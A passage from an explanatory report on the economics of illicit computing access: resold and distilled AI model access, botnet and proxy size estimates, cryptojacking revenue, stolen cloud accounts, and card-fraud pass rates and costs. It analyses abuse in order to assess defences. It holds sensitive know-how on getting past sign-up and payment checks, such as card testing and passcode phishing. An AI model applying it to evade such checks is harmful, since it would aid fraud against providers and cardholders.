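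Some resellers open their own accounts, while others use stolen keys. In several of its cases, Unit 42 traced large numbers of malicious requests to resale websites, and it estimates that these services can generate tens of millions of requests a day.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. The companies allegedly wanted to train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. According to Anthropic, such companies buy access from commercial resale services, one of which was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing those that Anthropic banned. The three companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs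 of Claude distillation* appeared.

Unlike PurpleUrchin's accounts, these were fraudulent because of who was using Claude and for what; Anthropic did not allege unpaid bills. Card checks do little to stop a customer who is willing to pay. Payment details did help with detection, since several of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests.

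Anthropic did not publish how long the accounts lasted, but the stock formula gives the number of new accounts the reseller would need each day to keep 20,000 live. If accounts lasted 30 days on average, it would need about 670 a day. If they lasted 10 days, it would need 2,000. Either the accounts lasted a fairly long time, or new ones were easy to open, or both.

Buyers of resold model access can't be sure they are getting the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers by searching researchers' published code for web addresses that replaced the official provider's. At least 187 academic papers had used these services. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the resellers, only one had a valid company registration, and four had closed by the time the study came out. The team tested 24 model connections at three of the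 more popular resellers, and 11 failed a test of whether the answers came from the advertised model. One Google model scored 84% on medical exam questions when the team used it directly, but about 37% through the resellers.

So anonymous buyers can easily find cheap access to some model, but they can depend less on keeping access to a particular one for months. However, the three resellers may not be typical of the other 14, and Zhang and colleagues could not establish where the resellers got their access.

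### What providers do about it

Many developer platforms tightened their free trials after the early mining campaigns. Morin reports that some added bot tests that slowed sign-up, and others began to require a valid card. A card check confirms that the card exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay the bill. PurpleUrchin got past several of these measures, and Clark has seen attackers register with temporary phone and card numbers.

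Quotas for new accounts have a better record, at least against people who have to open accounts in bulk. Clark estimated that miners who abused free access to Google's Vertex AI platform in 2023 earned only a dollar or two from each machine they started. The weak point is the decision to raise a quota. Providers have to raise quotas for growing customers, and Parks showed that a plausible business plan could be enough to get an increase. A history of paid bills would be better evidence than Parks's claim about 10,000 students, but waiting for one slows down honest start-ups. Anthropic responded to fraudulent accounts by tightening verification for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, whose special routes to access had attracted the most abuse.

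Companies can also demand money from pay-as-you-go customers before the billing period ends. Bakouch describes a tool from the payment company Stripe that predicts, as usage builds up, whether a customer is likely to pay. The company can then ask for a top-up or cut the customer off.

Spending caps and alerts are the main protection against stolen keys. Unit 42 recommends both, along with keys that expire quickly and keys that work only from the customer's own network. It warns that attackers who take over an administrator's account can remove the cap and turn off the alerts, so a cap protects better against a stolen key than against a stolen account. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products for this purpose, but the advice is sensible without them.

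Alerts based on activity are much faster than alerts based on cost. InfoQ notes that Amazon logs the start of a machine or a request to a model within minutes, but the charge can take up to a day to appear. Activity alerts still need a baseline, and METR had trouble with this. After the theft, METR added spending alerts to its keys where it could, began monitoring the keys for unusual use, and tried to eliminate the false alarms that had led its staff to ignore real ones.

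### Counts of what providers block

Case reports leave out failed attempts, but some companies publish counts of them. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reports that the company blocked about 1.6 million bot sign-up attempts an hour between April 2024 and April 2025. One bot can make thousands of attempts, so the number of people behind them may be small. Microsoft gave no figure for the bots that got in, so the share it stopped is unknown. About 1,600 accounts an hour would have got through if it stopped 99.9% of attempts, and about 16 if it stopped 99.999%.

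Lin and Wang report in *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* that Stripe's software blocked more than 550,000 high-risk free trials at four fast-growing AI businesses in two months, saving an estimated $4.4 million in computing costs. That is $8 a trial, close to the $7 to $15 a month that Morin estimated for each free account in the PurpleUrchin campaign. The two estimates come from different companies and years, and both suggest that a single free account is worth very little.

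The growth figures are harder to use. Lin and Wang write that Stripe detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025, while Subscription Insider's *Stripe's AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* quotes Stripe as saying that trial abuse had more than doubled in six months. Better detection would also raise the number of abusive trials detected, even if abuse had stayed the same.

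Sources report Stripe's best-known statistic differently. Bakouch writes that more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies are linked to people who open several accounts. Subscription Insider reports that bad actors make one in six attempted sign-ups, and Stripe's *Abuse prevention* says that one in six registrations are by bad actors "already known to Stripe". The first figure might include accounts that succeeded, the second counts attempts whatever their outcome, and the third excludes bad actors new to Stripe, so none of them measures the share of bad actors' attempts that succeed.

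The same Stripe page gives two other numbers that are more relevant. It claims 95% precision in blocking fraudulent trials, meaning that 95 of every 100 trials it blocks are fraudulent. Precision doesn't measure how many fraudulent trials it misses. The page also reports that fraudulent trials fell by 42% at businesses using the tool. If the number of attempts stayed constant and Stripe recognised all the fraud that got through, which is doubtful, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 42% and an abuser's cost per successful account rose by about 70%.

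Counts of failed attacks on organisations targeted by key thieves are even rarer. METR is an exception. In May 2026, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to advanced models, spent some time probing its public systems and apparently got no private data. METR learned from a tip that it was a target.

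## Measurements of botnets, residential proxies and cryptojacking

Someone who hijacks other people's devices doesn't need an account with a hosting company, and so avoids its sign-up checks. The devices' owners pay for the hardware, electricity and internet connection. How much this helps a criminal depends on how many devices can be hijacked and what they can do, and both are hard to measure.

### How researchers count a botnet

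A botnet's malware makes each hijacked device contact a control server, usually by looking up a domain name, and wait for instructions. The operator might tell the devices to flood a website with traffic or to relay traffic for paying customers. Residential proxy networks sell this relaying. As *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) describes, the customer's traffic normally goes through the seller's servers and then a device in somebody's home, so it reaches the website from a household's address. Some devices come with the relay software installed, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026), while others get it when the owner downloads an app that contains it.

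Infected devices have to find a control server, so researchers can count them by running a fake one, known as a *sinkhole*. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese security laboratory QiAnXin XLab, gives an example. In December 2025 the laboratory took over one of the control domains of Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of cheap Android TV boxes, and counted the addresses that connected and used Kimwolf's own message format.

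A sinkhole misses devices that are switched off or that use a different control domain, and Kimwolf had several such domains. When the operators moved their devices to new domains, XLab's daily count fell to about 200,000. Much of that fall probably occurred because XLab could no longer see the devices that had moved. DataDome, which sells bot detection, reports that in February 2026 the operators tried to connect 700,000 devices to an anonymity network and accidentally crippled the network.

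Network operators can watch the traffic between devices and control servers, but only where it crosses their own networks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the carrier Lumen had discarded traffic to more than 550 control servers of Kimwolf and a related botnet, Aisuru, since early October 2025.

Researchers can also scan the internet for devices with telltale traits, as DataDome did. Scans work poorly on devices behind a home router, because the router normally blocks connections from outside. The U.S. Justice Department alleges in *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* that Kimwolf targeted such devices.

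Infoblox, which monitors domain lookups for companies, found that nearly 25% of its cloud customers had looked up Kimwolf domains. The figure counts organisations, so one employee's phone is enough to include a large company. Infoblox interpreted the lookups as Kimwolf probing for vulnerable devices, which doesn't prove that it found any.

### Why addresses and devices differ

Most of these methods count IP addresses. XLab saw about 1.36 million on 3 December, 1.83 million on 4 December and 1.5 million on 5 December. These counts total 4.69 million but include only about 2.7 million distinct addresses. Some 870,000 of the distinct addresses appeared on the first or third day but not on the second. They belonged either to devices that were offline on 4 December or to devices that XLab also counted under another address, and the published figures don't show how many were in each group.

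Home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so the overcount grows the longer the count runs. The U.S. Justice Department linked 911 S5, a residential proxy service built on hijacked Windows computers, to more than 19 million addresses between 2014 and July 2022, only 613,841 of them in the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Department of Justice says it has taken down a large botnet* (2024) pointed out that an address is not the same as a computer, and the indictment refers only to "millions" of computers. A computer that stayed infected for a year and got a new address every month would have added twelve addresses to the total.

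Shared addresses cause the opposite error, an undercount. Several TV boxes in one home usually appear under one address, and mobile networks can put many phones behind one. *Static Attribution* cites a Japanese study in which most residential proxy hosts were mobile devices, so the undercount may be large for some networks. Researchers can't easily correct for it because there is no ground truth about which addresses are massively shared at a given time, as *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) acknowledges.

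XLab concluded that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices, mainly because it was seeing only part of the botnet even on 4 December, when somebody else's takedown of other control servers drove more devices than usual to the sinkhole. This doesn't quite prove the figure, since a device can change its address within a day. But the estimate is unlikely to be far too high, because the security firm Synthient separately put Kimwolf at more than 2 million devices by January 2026, according to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*.

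### Sizes of recent networks

Aisuru appeared in late 2024, and its operators used it to start Kimwolf in October 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). If Kimwolf reached 2 million devices about three months later, it gained an average of more than 20,000 a day. PurpleUrchin opened at most 7,200 GitHub accounts a day at its peak.

Google acted against two large proxy networks in 2026, IPIDEA in January (Reuters, *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*, 2026) and Popa in July. KrebsOnSecurity says Popa had been relaying traffic through consumer TV boxes for four years.

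| Network | Date of figure | Published size | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 911 S5 | 2014 to July 2022 | More than 19 million | Addresses over the whole period | U.S. Justice Department |
| Kimwolf | 4 December 2025 | 1.83 million | Addresses on one day | QiAnXin XLab |
| Kimwolf | January 2026 | More than 2 million | Android TV devices | CyberScoop, citing Synthient |
| IPIDEA | January 2026 | "Millions" | Devices that Google's action took from the network | Reuters |
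| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | March 2026 | More than 3 million | Devices in all four botnets | U.S. Justice Department |
| Popa | July 2026 | At least 2 million | Devices | Google Threat Intelligence Group |

Adding these counts together would be a mistake because they may include the same device more than once. XLab found that Aisuru and Kimwolf had spread through the same scripts and were present on the same devices, and the Justice Department's announcement doesn't explain how it counted a device with two infections. Kimwolf also spread through residential proxy networks, so many of its devices were probably already relays for someone else.

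BADBOX 2.0, which Qurium (2026) dates to 2023–2025, grew out of a scheme in which cheap Android boxes and phones left the warehouse with malware on them. Google found Popa components made for BADBOX 2.0, and KrebsOnSecurity reports that Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot suggesting they had accessed BADBOX 2.0's control panel. A single TV box could therefore belong to all three networks.

Reselling among proxy providers is another source of double counting. Google says many popular proxy brands resell Popa under their own names. It also saw operators who had lost devices buy capacity from competitors, so a network's apparent size after a takedown is a poor guide to how many devices it still controls.

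Operators who hijack devices avoid the sign-up check for those devices, but they still need control servers and other services. Google disabled accounts that Popa's operators were using for control. Other people took down Kimwolf's domains at least three times before its operators began storing the control server's location on the Ethereum blockchain, where no company can delete it. Carriers can still discard traffic to the server itself, so the operators used many servers. They boasted of having hundreds, which is believable because Lumen counted more than 550.

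A botnet may also have a human operator who can be held accountable. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa in May 2026 on suspicion of building and running the Kimwolf botnet.

### What mining malware earned

*Cryptojacking*, mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines without permission, is useful evidence because its earnings put a price on the stolen computing. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) is the largest attempt to measure those earnings. It collected 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019 and identified about 1.2 million as mining malware or its supporting files.

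Most of the mining was for Monero, a currency that hides its transactions and that ordinary computers can still mine. Monero's public ledger doesn't show who received what, so Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used data from mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and divide the reward. To get paid, each miner has to give the pool a wallet address or some other identifier. The researchers extracted these identifiers from the malware by examining the files and running them in isolation, then asked the main pools how much each wallet had received. They grouped samples that shared a wallet, a download server or other infrastructure into campaigns.

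The study traced about 741,000 Monero to 2,235 campaigns. This was 4.37% of all Monero in circulation and worth about $58 million, using the exchange rate at the time of each pool payment where it was known. The ten largest campaigns received 60% of the coins, and one received 22%. In the study's breakdown, 2,013 campaigns, or 90%, received less than 100 Monero each (worth $5,400 at the study's average rate of $54), although its text says 99%.

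The dollar total is less certain than the coin total because nobody knows when the criminals sold their coins. The researchers valued one campaign's 42,069 Monero at $323,000 and another's 23,300 at $2 million, because the second campaign was paid when the price was higher. If the first campaign's operators held their coins, they could have made far more than the estimate.

Both totals are probably too low. Another 5,008 campaigns used email addresses as identifiers, nearly always at one pool that doesn't publish payments, so the researchers couldn't estimate their earnings. That is more than twice the number of campaigns whose earnings they could estimate. They also generally required ten antivirus products to flag a sample before counting it as malware, which excluded the miners that were best at hiding. Private pools and other untraceable coins would add to the totals. Some criminals might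 have mined on their own computers with the same wallets, which would make the totals too high, but this is unlikely to have contributed much.

When earnings are so concentrated, missing a few wallets can change a revenue estimate a lot. In an extreme example from ransomware, *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) attributes $4.1 million to a group called BlackMatter, all of it paid to a single known address, so the estimate would have been zero if researchers had not found that address.

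Wallet tracing also misses infections that earn nothing. Monero changed its mining algorithm three times during the study, and malware that nobody updated kept using the victim's processor without producing valid work, so it disappeared from the payment data. Only 28% of campaigns were still receiving payments after the first change in April 2018, 11% after the second and 3.5% after the third. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggest more frequent changes as a countermeasure. That seems reasonable, but 63% of all campaigns lasted less than a year, so many would have stopped without them.

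Pools are a possible chokepoint because they can refuse to pay. When the researchers reported wallets from the largest campaign, one pool banned two of them, and the campaign moved its mining to another pool. Payments fell considerably afterwards, but the second algorithm change came in the same month, so it isn't clear how much the ban contributed. Some pools refused to ban anyone. About half of all campaigns had used more than one pool, as had 97% of those that earned over 1,000 Monero.

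Mining inside web browsers depended much more on a single supplier. *The Dangerous Combo* (2022) reports that 81% of cryptojacking websites between 2017 and 2019 used scripts from Coinhive. Coinhive closed in March 2019, and by the first quarter of 2020 browser mining had fallen by 99%. Symantec later reported a 163% increase, but if the two measurements are comparable, browser mining was still at less than 3% of its earlier level.

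Browser mining earned little money even at its height. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil cite an earlier study that found 1,735 mining websites and estimated their combined revenue at $188,878 a month, or about $109 per site. They consider such estimates unreliable because the figures depend on guesses about how many people visit each site and for how long.

### Mining in stolen cloud accounts

Cloud accounts give thieves access to much better hardware. Microsoft explained in 2023 that mining on rented cloud machines costs more than it earns, so it is profitable only if someone else pays for the machines. Nearly all the hijacked accounts its investigators examined lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

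Cryptojackers work quickly. In a campaign that began on 2 November 2025, miners were running within 10 minutes of the intruder's first access to a customer's account, according to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign*. Microsoft describes an attack in which the intruder took three hours to start all the machines, one region after another.

There is less evidence on how long detection takes. AWS (Amazon's cloud business) writes that its monitoring identified the campaign and "quickly alerted customers", but gives no time. Microsoft found that some quota increases came up to a month before the thieves started any machines. If the thieves requested those increases themselves, they kept their access for up to a month without anyone removing them. That would make *T*, the time until removal, much longer for the stolen account than for the mining. Mining is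 easier to notice, and Microsoft lists several signs of it, such as a user who has never started a machine suddenly starting many with graphics processors (GPUs).

A provider can also compare activity across customers. AWS first recognised the November campaign because its engineers saw similar techniques in several accounts, a pattern that none of the victims could have seen alone.

The number of victims is unknown. AWS reports more than 100,000 downloads of the software package that contained the miner, but a single attack could set up more than 50 groups of machines and request ten copies of the miner in each. If each copy required one download, about 200 attacks of that size could have produced 100,000 downloads.

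ADMIN Magazine's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure* cites a widely repeated figure from a September 2022 Google report, that 65% of compromised cloud accounts were used for cryptomining. The figure covers only compromises that somebody discovered. Mining is easy to notice because it runs up a large bill, while an intruder who quietly copies data may never be detected, so mining's true share was probably lower.

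Cryptojacking victims lose far more than the thieves earn. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) traced more than $8,100 in cryptocurrency to TeamTNT, a group that mined on stolen cloud infrastructure, and put the cost to victims at more than $430,000, or $53 for every dollar earned. Clark later applied this ratio to free-trial abuse. The ratio comes from stolen accounts, which helps explain why PurpleUrchin's ratio was so much higher.

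Lang (2022), in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, says TeamTNT's full impact can't be known, so the $8,100 is a minimum. Sysdig's ratio of victims' costs to the thief's earnings could still be about right if the mining it missed was similar to the mining it found. Microsoft has seen attacks that cost victims more than $300,000 in fees. At Sysdig's ratio, the thief would have made less than $6,000 from a $300,000 bill.

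These ratios measure how badly mining turns computing into money. A thief who wanted the computing itself would lose nothing in the conversion.

### What hijacked machines can do

The devices in the botnet counts are mostly TV boxes, cameras, video recorders, routers and home computers. They have weak processors, and none of them normally contains a data-centre GPU, the kind that runs large AI models. Pool records give a rough idea of what such machines earn from mining. The two wallets that the pool banned received work from 5,352 and 8,099 IP addresses and mined 363 and 1,284 Monero respectively. At $54 per Monero, that is about $4 and $9 per address. Earnings per device would be somewhat higher if devices changed addresses during the mining.

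Botnets have an abundance of IP addresses. XLab found that Kimwolf's operators used the botnet mainly to relay traffic. Criminals are willing to pay for this service. The Record's *Botnet down and administrator arrested in 911 S5 case, FBI says* reports that 911 S5's alleged administrator took about $99 million from subscribers. That averages roughly $12 million a year from 2014 to mid-2022, close to the roughly $13 million a year that all 2,235 campaigns in the Monero study earned together.

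Demand has stayed high since then. In one week of January 2026, more than 550 of the threat groups that Google tracks used IPIDEA addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. In one week that June, Google saw 316 groups of attackers using addresses it suspected belonged to Popa. Both counts are minimums, since Google can count only attackers it already knows about.

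Thieves use stolen cloud accounts to run large accelerators. In Microsoft's cases, they most often abused three NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the T4, V100 and A100. The A100 mined seven times as fast as the T4. In the November 2025 campaign, the intruder also targeted GPU and machine-learning machines, and set groups of machines to grow from 20 to as many as 999. Each victim's quotas determined the actual limit, and AWS doesn't report how many machines the intruder obtained.

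Quotas also limited the thieves in Microsoft's cases. Thieves without permission to raise a quota used whatever the customer already had, often until it ran out in several regions. Requesting an increase was risky because Microsoft reviews the requests, and some need a support ticket. An account that has never used GPUs may have little or no quota for them, so a thief who wants many GPUs needs either a customer who already uses them or a successful request for an increase. The number of stolen accounts is therefore a poor measure of how much AI computing a thief can get.

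Hijacked home devices are more useful for getting past other companies' IP blocklists, because a proxy network supplies a new home IP address for each attempt. 911 S5 took in only about $5 for each of its 19 million IP addresses. An operation that opens accounts in bulk is more likely to run short of cards or phone numbers than of IP addresses.

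## Fraud statistics on stolen cards used online

Someone opening accounts under false names can get a new IP address for almost nothing, but most hosts also ask for a payment card. Banks and regulators count card fraud more thoroughly than most cybercrime because someone has to absorb each loss. Their statistics don't separate cloud accounts from other purchases, but they give a rough idea of how often stolen cards work online. The economics of card fraud also explain why merchants don't try to stop every stolen card.

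### From checkout to chargeback

Suppose someone uses a stolen card number to rent a server for $100. The card details usually go straight to a *payment processor*, such as Stripe, which connects the hosting company (the *merchant*) to the card system. The merchant, the processor or both then score the order for fraud risk. Their software compares the billing address with the location of the IP address, counts how many cards the same device has tried recently, and checks the order size, the email address's history, and technical traits of the browser and device. If the score is high, the merchant can refuse the order, hold it for manual review, or ask for proof that the customer is the cardholder.

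That proof comes through 3-D Secure. The cardholder's bank, or *issuer*, either lets the order through silently or asks for confirmation, for instance with a one-time passcode or in a banking app. For most electronic payments, European law requires *strong customer authentication*, which means the customer must supply two of three kinds of evidence: something they know, something they have, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the resulting code works only for that amount and that payee, so a criminal who intercepts it can't use it for a bigger purchase elsewhere.

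The processor next sends an authorisation request to the merchant's bank (the *acquirer*), which passes it through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer. The network may add its own risk score. The issuer checks that the card is valid and the money is there, compares the purchase with the cardholder's usual spending, and answers within a few seconds. The merchant generally knows much more than the issuer about the device, but much less about the cardholder's other purchases.

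An approval is only a promise to pay. At settlement, usually a day or more later, the issuer sends the money through the network to the acquirer, which credits the merchant after deducting fees. The server is normally running by then. The real cardholder may not notice the charge for weeks, and card networks generally allow about four months to dispute it. The issuer then refunds the cardholder and reverses the payment through the network with a chargeback, and the acquirer takes the $100 back from the merchant, often with a fee. If the merchant has disappeared, the acquirer bears the loss, so acquirers have a good reason to check merchants before accepting them.

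If the cardholder appeared to confirm the purchase through 3-D Secure, network rules generally move the fraud loss from the merchant to the card issuer. In Europe, a payment firm that uses an exemption to skip authentication becomes liable for unauthorised payments, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB).

Who ends up bearing the losses varies widely between countries. In the United States, merchants bore 65.1% of losses on *card-not-present* debit payments (those made online, by phone or by mail) in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025). The Board assumed that acquirers pass every chargeback on to merchants. In the European Economic Area (EEA), cardholders bore 38% of all card fraud losses in 2024, though in Ireland payment firms covered more than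 80%. British banks refund almost every victim, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade body.

### The official rates

The usual measure of card fraud is its share of the money spent.

| Region and year | Payments counted | Fraud as a share of value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEA, 2024 | All payments with cards issued there | 0.033% | EBA and ECB |
| EEA, 2024 | Remote payments with those cards, chiefly online | 0.091% | EBA and ECB |
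| UK, 2025 | All spending on UK-issued cards | 0.057% | UK Finance |
| US, 2023 | All debit and prepaid card payments at issuers with at least $10 billion in assets | 0.176% | Federal Reserve Board |

These rates aren't comparable across the three regions because their denominators differ. The American figure leaves out credit cards and smaller banks, and the British ratio covers shops as well as websites. In the EEA, online payments made up 28% of card spending but about 83% of card fraud. The Federal Reserve Board attributes 54.3% of American debit fraud losses to card-not-present payments. These were almost half of all debit spending, which implies a fraud rate of about 0.2% for card-not-present payments.

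Some of this fraud moved online when in-person checks improved. British losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, which UK Finance attributes to chip cards. Remote purchase fraud hardly changed over the same period, from £432.3 million to £423.5 million. In the United States, however, the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City found that counterfeiting on the largest type of debit network did not decline between 2015 and 2021, despite the introduction of chips, and that card-not-present fraud rose.

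### The share of attempts that succeed

A fraud rate of 0.057% doesn't mean that card checks stop nearly all fraud, because it doesn't measure how often criminals fail. In an invented example, a merchant receives 1,000,000 orders, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are fraudulent. Its screening software catches 90% of the frauds, missing 500, and wrongly flags 1% of the honest orders. If the merchant refuses every flagged order, it accepts 985,550 orders, including the 500 frauds. Its published fraud rate would be about 0.05%, even though one in ten fraudulent attempts succeeded.

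The published rate also depends on how many criminals try. If 10,000 of the million orders were fraudulent, the same software would let 1,000 through and the rate would double to 0.1%, although each criminal's chance of success would be unchanged.

Few organisations publish the share of fraud attempts that succeed. The British figures come closest because UK Finance also collects the value of fraud its members prevent. In 2025 its members stopped £1,333.3 million of attempted card fraud and lost £594.9 million, so about 31% of the attempted value got through, down from about 39% in 2016. The checks have improved slowly and still let through a large share of fraud.

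That 31% is the closest official statistic to the pass rate *p*, but it covers every kind of card fraud, including thefts of physical cards. It is also a share of money rather than of attempts. Banks may spot large attempts more easily, in which case more than 31% of attempts would succeed. Merchants don't report to UK Finance, so the prevented total probably omits orders they refused before contacting a bank, which would make the true success rate lower. Repeated attempts on a blocked card might also inflate that total.

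A merchant that has refused six cards from one device will probably refuse the seventh, so repeated attempts help a criminal less than one would expect from the pass rate alone. The criminal therefore needs to change the device and address along with the card.

### What strong authentication adds

Card payments inside the EEA without strong authentication had about twice the fraud rate of authenticated ones in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. For payments to merchants whose payment firm was outside the EEA, the ratio was three to one by value. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports that in Cyprus in the first half of 2025, fraud made up 0.011% of the value of authenticated card payments and 0.037% of the value of unauthenticated ones.

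These comparisons don't measure the effect of authentication very well, because the authenticated payments weren't chosen at random. Most of the unauthenticated payments in Europe are contactless ones in shops, where fraud is rare. They lower the unauthenticated fraud rate, so the gap for online payments alone may be wider than two to one. For bank transfers, authenticated payments even had the higher fraud rate, which the EBA and ECB attribute to banks authenticating the larger and riskier ones.

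A comparison between countries offers some further evidence that requiring strong authentication reduces fraud. The Kansas City Fed calculates that card-not-present fraud was 0.103% of transaction value in the EEA in 2023 and 0.192% in Australia, and that the rates on both types of American debit network were higher still. The United States has no general legal requirement for strong authentication. However, the American data cover only debit cards from larger banks, and American merchants may attract more criminals for other reasons.

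European payment firms skip authentication for many online purchases. They may exempt a payment of up to €500 if their own analysis rates it as low-risk, and in 2024 this exemption accounted for 29% of remote card payments made without authentication. In the second half of that year, fraud made up 0.08% of the value of these exempted payments, slightly less than the 0.091% for remote card payments in general. Fraud rates were therefore about the same with risk scoring alone as with the mix of checks used across remote card payments, though the scored payments were less risky to begin with.

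Another 22% were merchant-initiated payments. The customer authenticates once, when agreeing to future charges, and the merchant then charges the card without asking again. A cloud company that bills monthly for metered use would typically work this way. In the second half of 2024, fraud made up 0.12% of the value of these payments. This is awkward for a host because the cardholder authenticates when opening the account, when the bill is zero, and the large charge comes later.

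Criminals also get past authentication. UK Finance reports that they trick cardholders into revealing one-time passcodes, then use the passcodes for a single purchase or to add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. Criminals who control a card account may be able to receive the passcodes themselves. In 2025 British banks recorded 82,030 cases in which someone took over a genuine card account and 21,141 in which someone opened a card account in another person's name. Both numbers are small compared with the 3.2 million cases of remote purchase fraud, each of which is one defrauded card.

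Tricking people one at a time takes work, and UK Finance credits the passcodes with reducing the average loss. The average loss per case of remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases more than doubled, so criminals took nearly as much money in total. The lower average helps banks but would do little to stop someone who wants a server, because £132 is plenty to open an account and rent a modest machine for a month.

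### What a stolen card costs

The cost per attempt, *c*, depends partly on the price of card numbers. In *Swiped* (2021), Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues analysed four years of leaked transaction records from a large underground shop for stolen cards. Because the records came from the business itself, like the MaxiDed database, the team could count sales instead of guessing them from advertisements. The shop listed more than 19 million card numbers and took in close to $104 million.

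About 97% of the stock was magnetic stripe data, which criminals mostly copy onto counterfeit cards for use in shops. Customers bought only about 40% of it, but 83% of the card details meant for online use, which seemed to be in short supply. Applying these percentages, from Aliapoulios and colleagues, to the 19 million cards gives about 7.4 million stripe records and 470,000 sets of online details sold. Dividing the revenue by the total sold gives an average price of about $13.

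An older study, published by Bulakh and Gupta in 2015, also found low prices. Almost 70% of the cards in the shops they examined cost no more than a bank would spend on issuing a replacement.

If each attempt used up a $13 card and 31% of attempts succeeded, a successful payment would cost about $42. This estimate is very rough, since the price is mostly for the wrong kind of card and the two numbers come from different countries and years. It still helps explain which attackers would bother to buy stolen cards. A free developer account of the kind PurpleUrchin used provided computing worth $7 to $15 a month, so buying a good stolen card for each one would not have been worthwhile. But $42 is very little to spend on an account with a high quota and a month's credit.

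Many stolen card numbers no longer work when the criminal gets them, because the cardholder or bank has cancelled the card. UK Finance's intelligence unit helps banks with this, and passed 2.8 million compromised card numbers back to issuers in 2025. Criminals therefore use *card testing*, attempting many small payments, usually with bots, to find the cards that still work.

Processors see these bursts across many merchants at once, so they are well placed to stop them. Stripe announced in May 2025 that a new model, trained on tens of billions of payments, had raised the share of card-testing attacks it detected at large businesses from 59% to 97%. Those figures are hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, and they can include only the attacks that Stripe eventually recognised. Better detection of testing should raise *c*, since the criminal has to pay for more dead cards, but a buyer who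 needs one live card can keep trying untested ones.

### Why merchants accept some fraud

The merchant in the invented example could catch more than 90% of frauds by making its software stricter, but whether it should depends on how many honest customers it would turn away. Flagging 1% of the 995,000 honest orders produces 9,950 false alarms. Adding the 4,500 frauds caught brings the total to 14,450 flags, of which only 31% are correct. Most flags are wrong despite the low error rate because honest orders outnumber fraudulent ones by 199 to 1.

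Suppose every order is worth $100, the goods cost the merchant $80, and a chargeback adds $20 in fees. The merchant then loses $100 on each fraudulent order it accepts and $20 of profit on each honest order it refuses. The software prevents $450,000 in fraud losses and costs $199,000 in lost profit, so the merchant is $251,000 better off with it.

A stricter setting might catch 95% of frauds and flag 3% of honest orders. It would stop another 250 frauds, saving $25,000, but turn away another 19,900 honest customers, costing $398,000. A merchant that cares about profit would therefore keep the looser setting and accept the 500 frauds it misses. These are the *tolerated level of fraud*, the amount that would cost more to prevent than to accept.

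The same reasoning gives a rule for a single order. If *G* is the profit on an honest order and *L* the loss on a fraudulent one, the merchant does best to

**refuse the order when its chance of being fraudulent exceeds G / (G + L)**

For the shop above, the threshold is 20 / 120, or about 17%. A software seller whose $100 order costs $30 to supply makes $70 on an honest order and loses $50 on a fraudulent one, including the fee, so its threshold is 58%. It should accept even an order that is slightly more likely to be fraudulent than honest. If it refused all 14,450 flagged orders, it would avoid $225,000 in fraud losses but give up $696,500 in profit from honest orders.

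Merchants can ask for 3-D Secure on a flagged order instead of refusing it, and most honest customers will get through with a little annoyance. Card networks also limit how much fraud a merchant can accept, because they penalise merchants with too many disputes and can eventually cut them off. Merchants still have to weigh fraud against lost sales, because asking every customer for proof also loses some sales.

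Regulators also accept that expected fraud is part of the price of every purchase. American law limits the fee that a large bank may charge a merchant for each debit payment, with a base cap of 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase. The Federal Reserve Board (2023) explained that it based the percentage part on issuers' fraud losses.

The American figures also suggest that card issuers, which decide whether to approve a payment, have had little reason to become stricter. Total debit fraud at large issuers rose from 0.078% of transaction value in 2011 to 0.176% in 2023, but the issuers' share of the losses fell from 59.8% to 28.3%. Multiplying these figures shows that issuers' own losses rose only from about 0.047% of transaction value to 0.050%. Merchants and cardholders absorbed the rest of the increase.

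These calculations leave out harm to strangers, so low fraud losses are weak evidence that a host keeps out dangerous customers.

### Why computing is harder to protect than parcels

A shop that ships goods has some time after approving a payment before it loses the goods, so an employee can review a doubtful order and cancel it. The shop also has a delivery address, which may link several orders paid for with different cards and gives the police a location to investigate.

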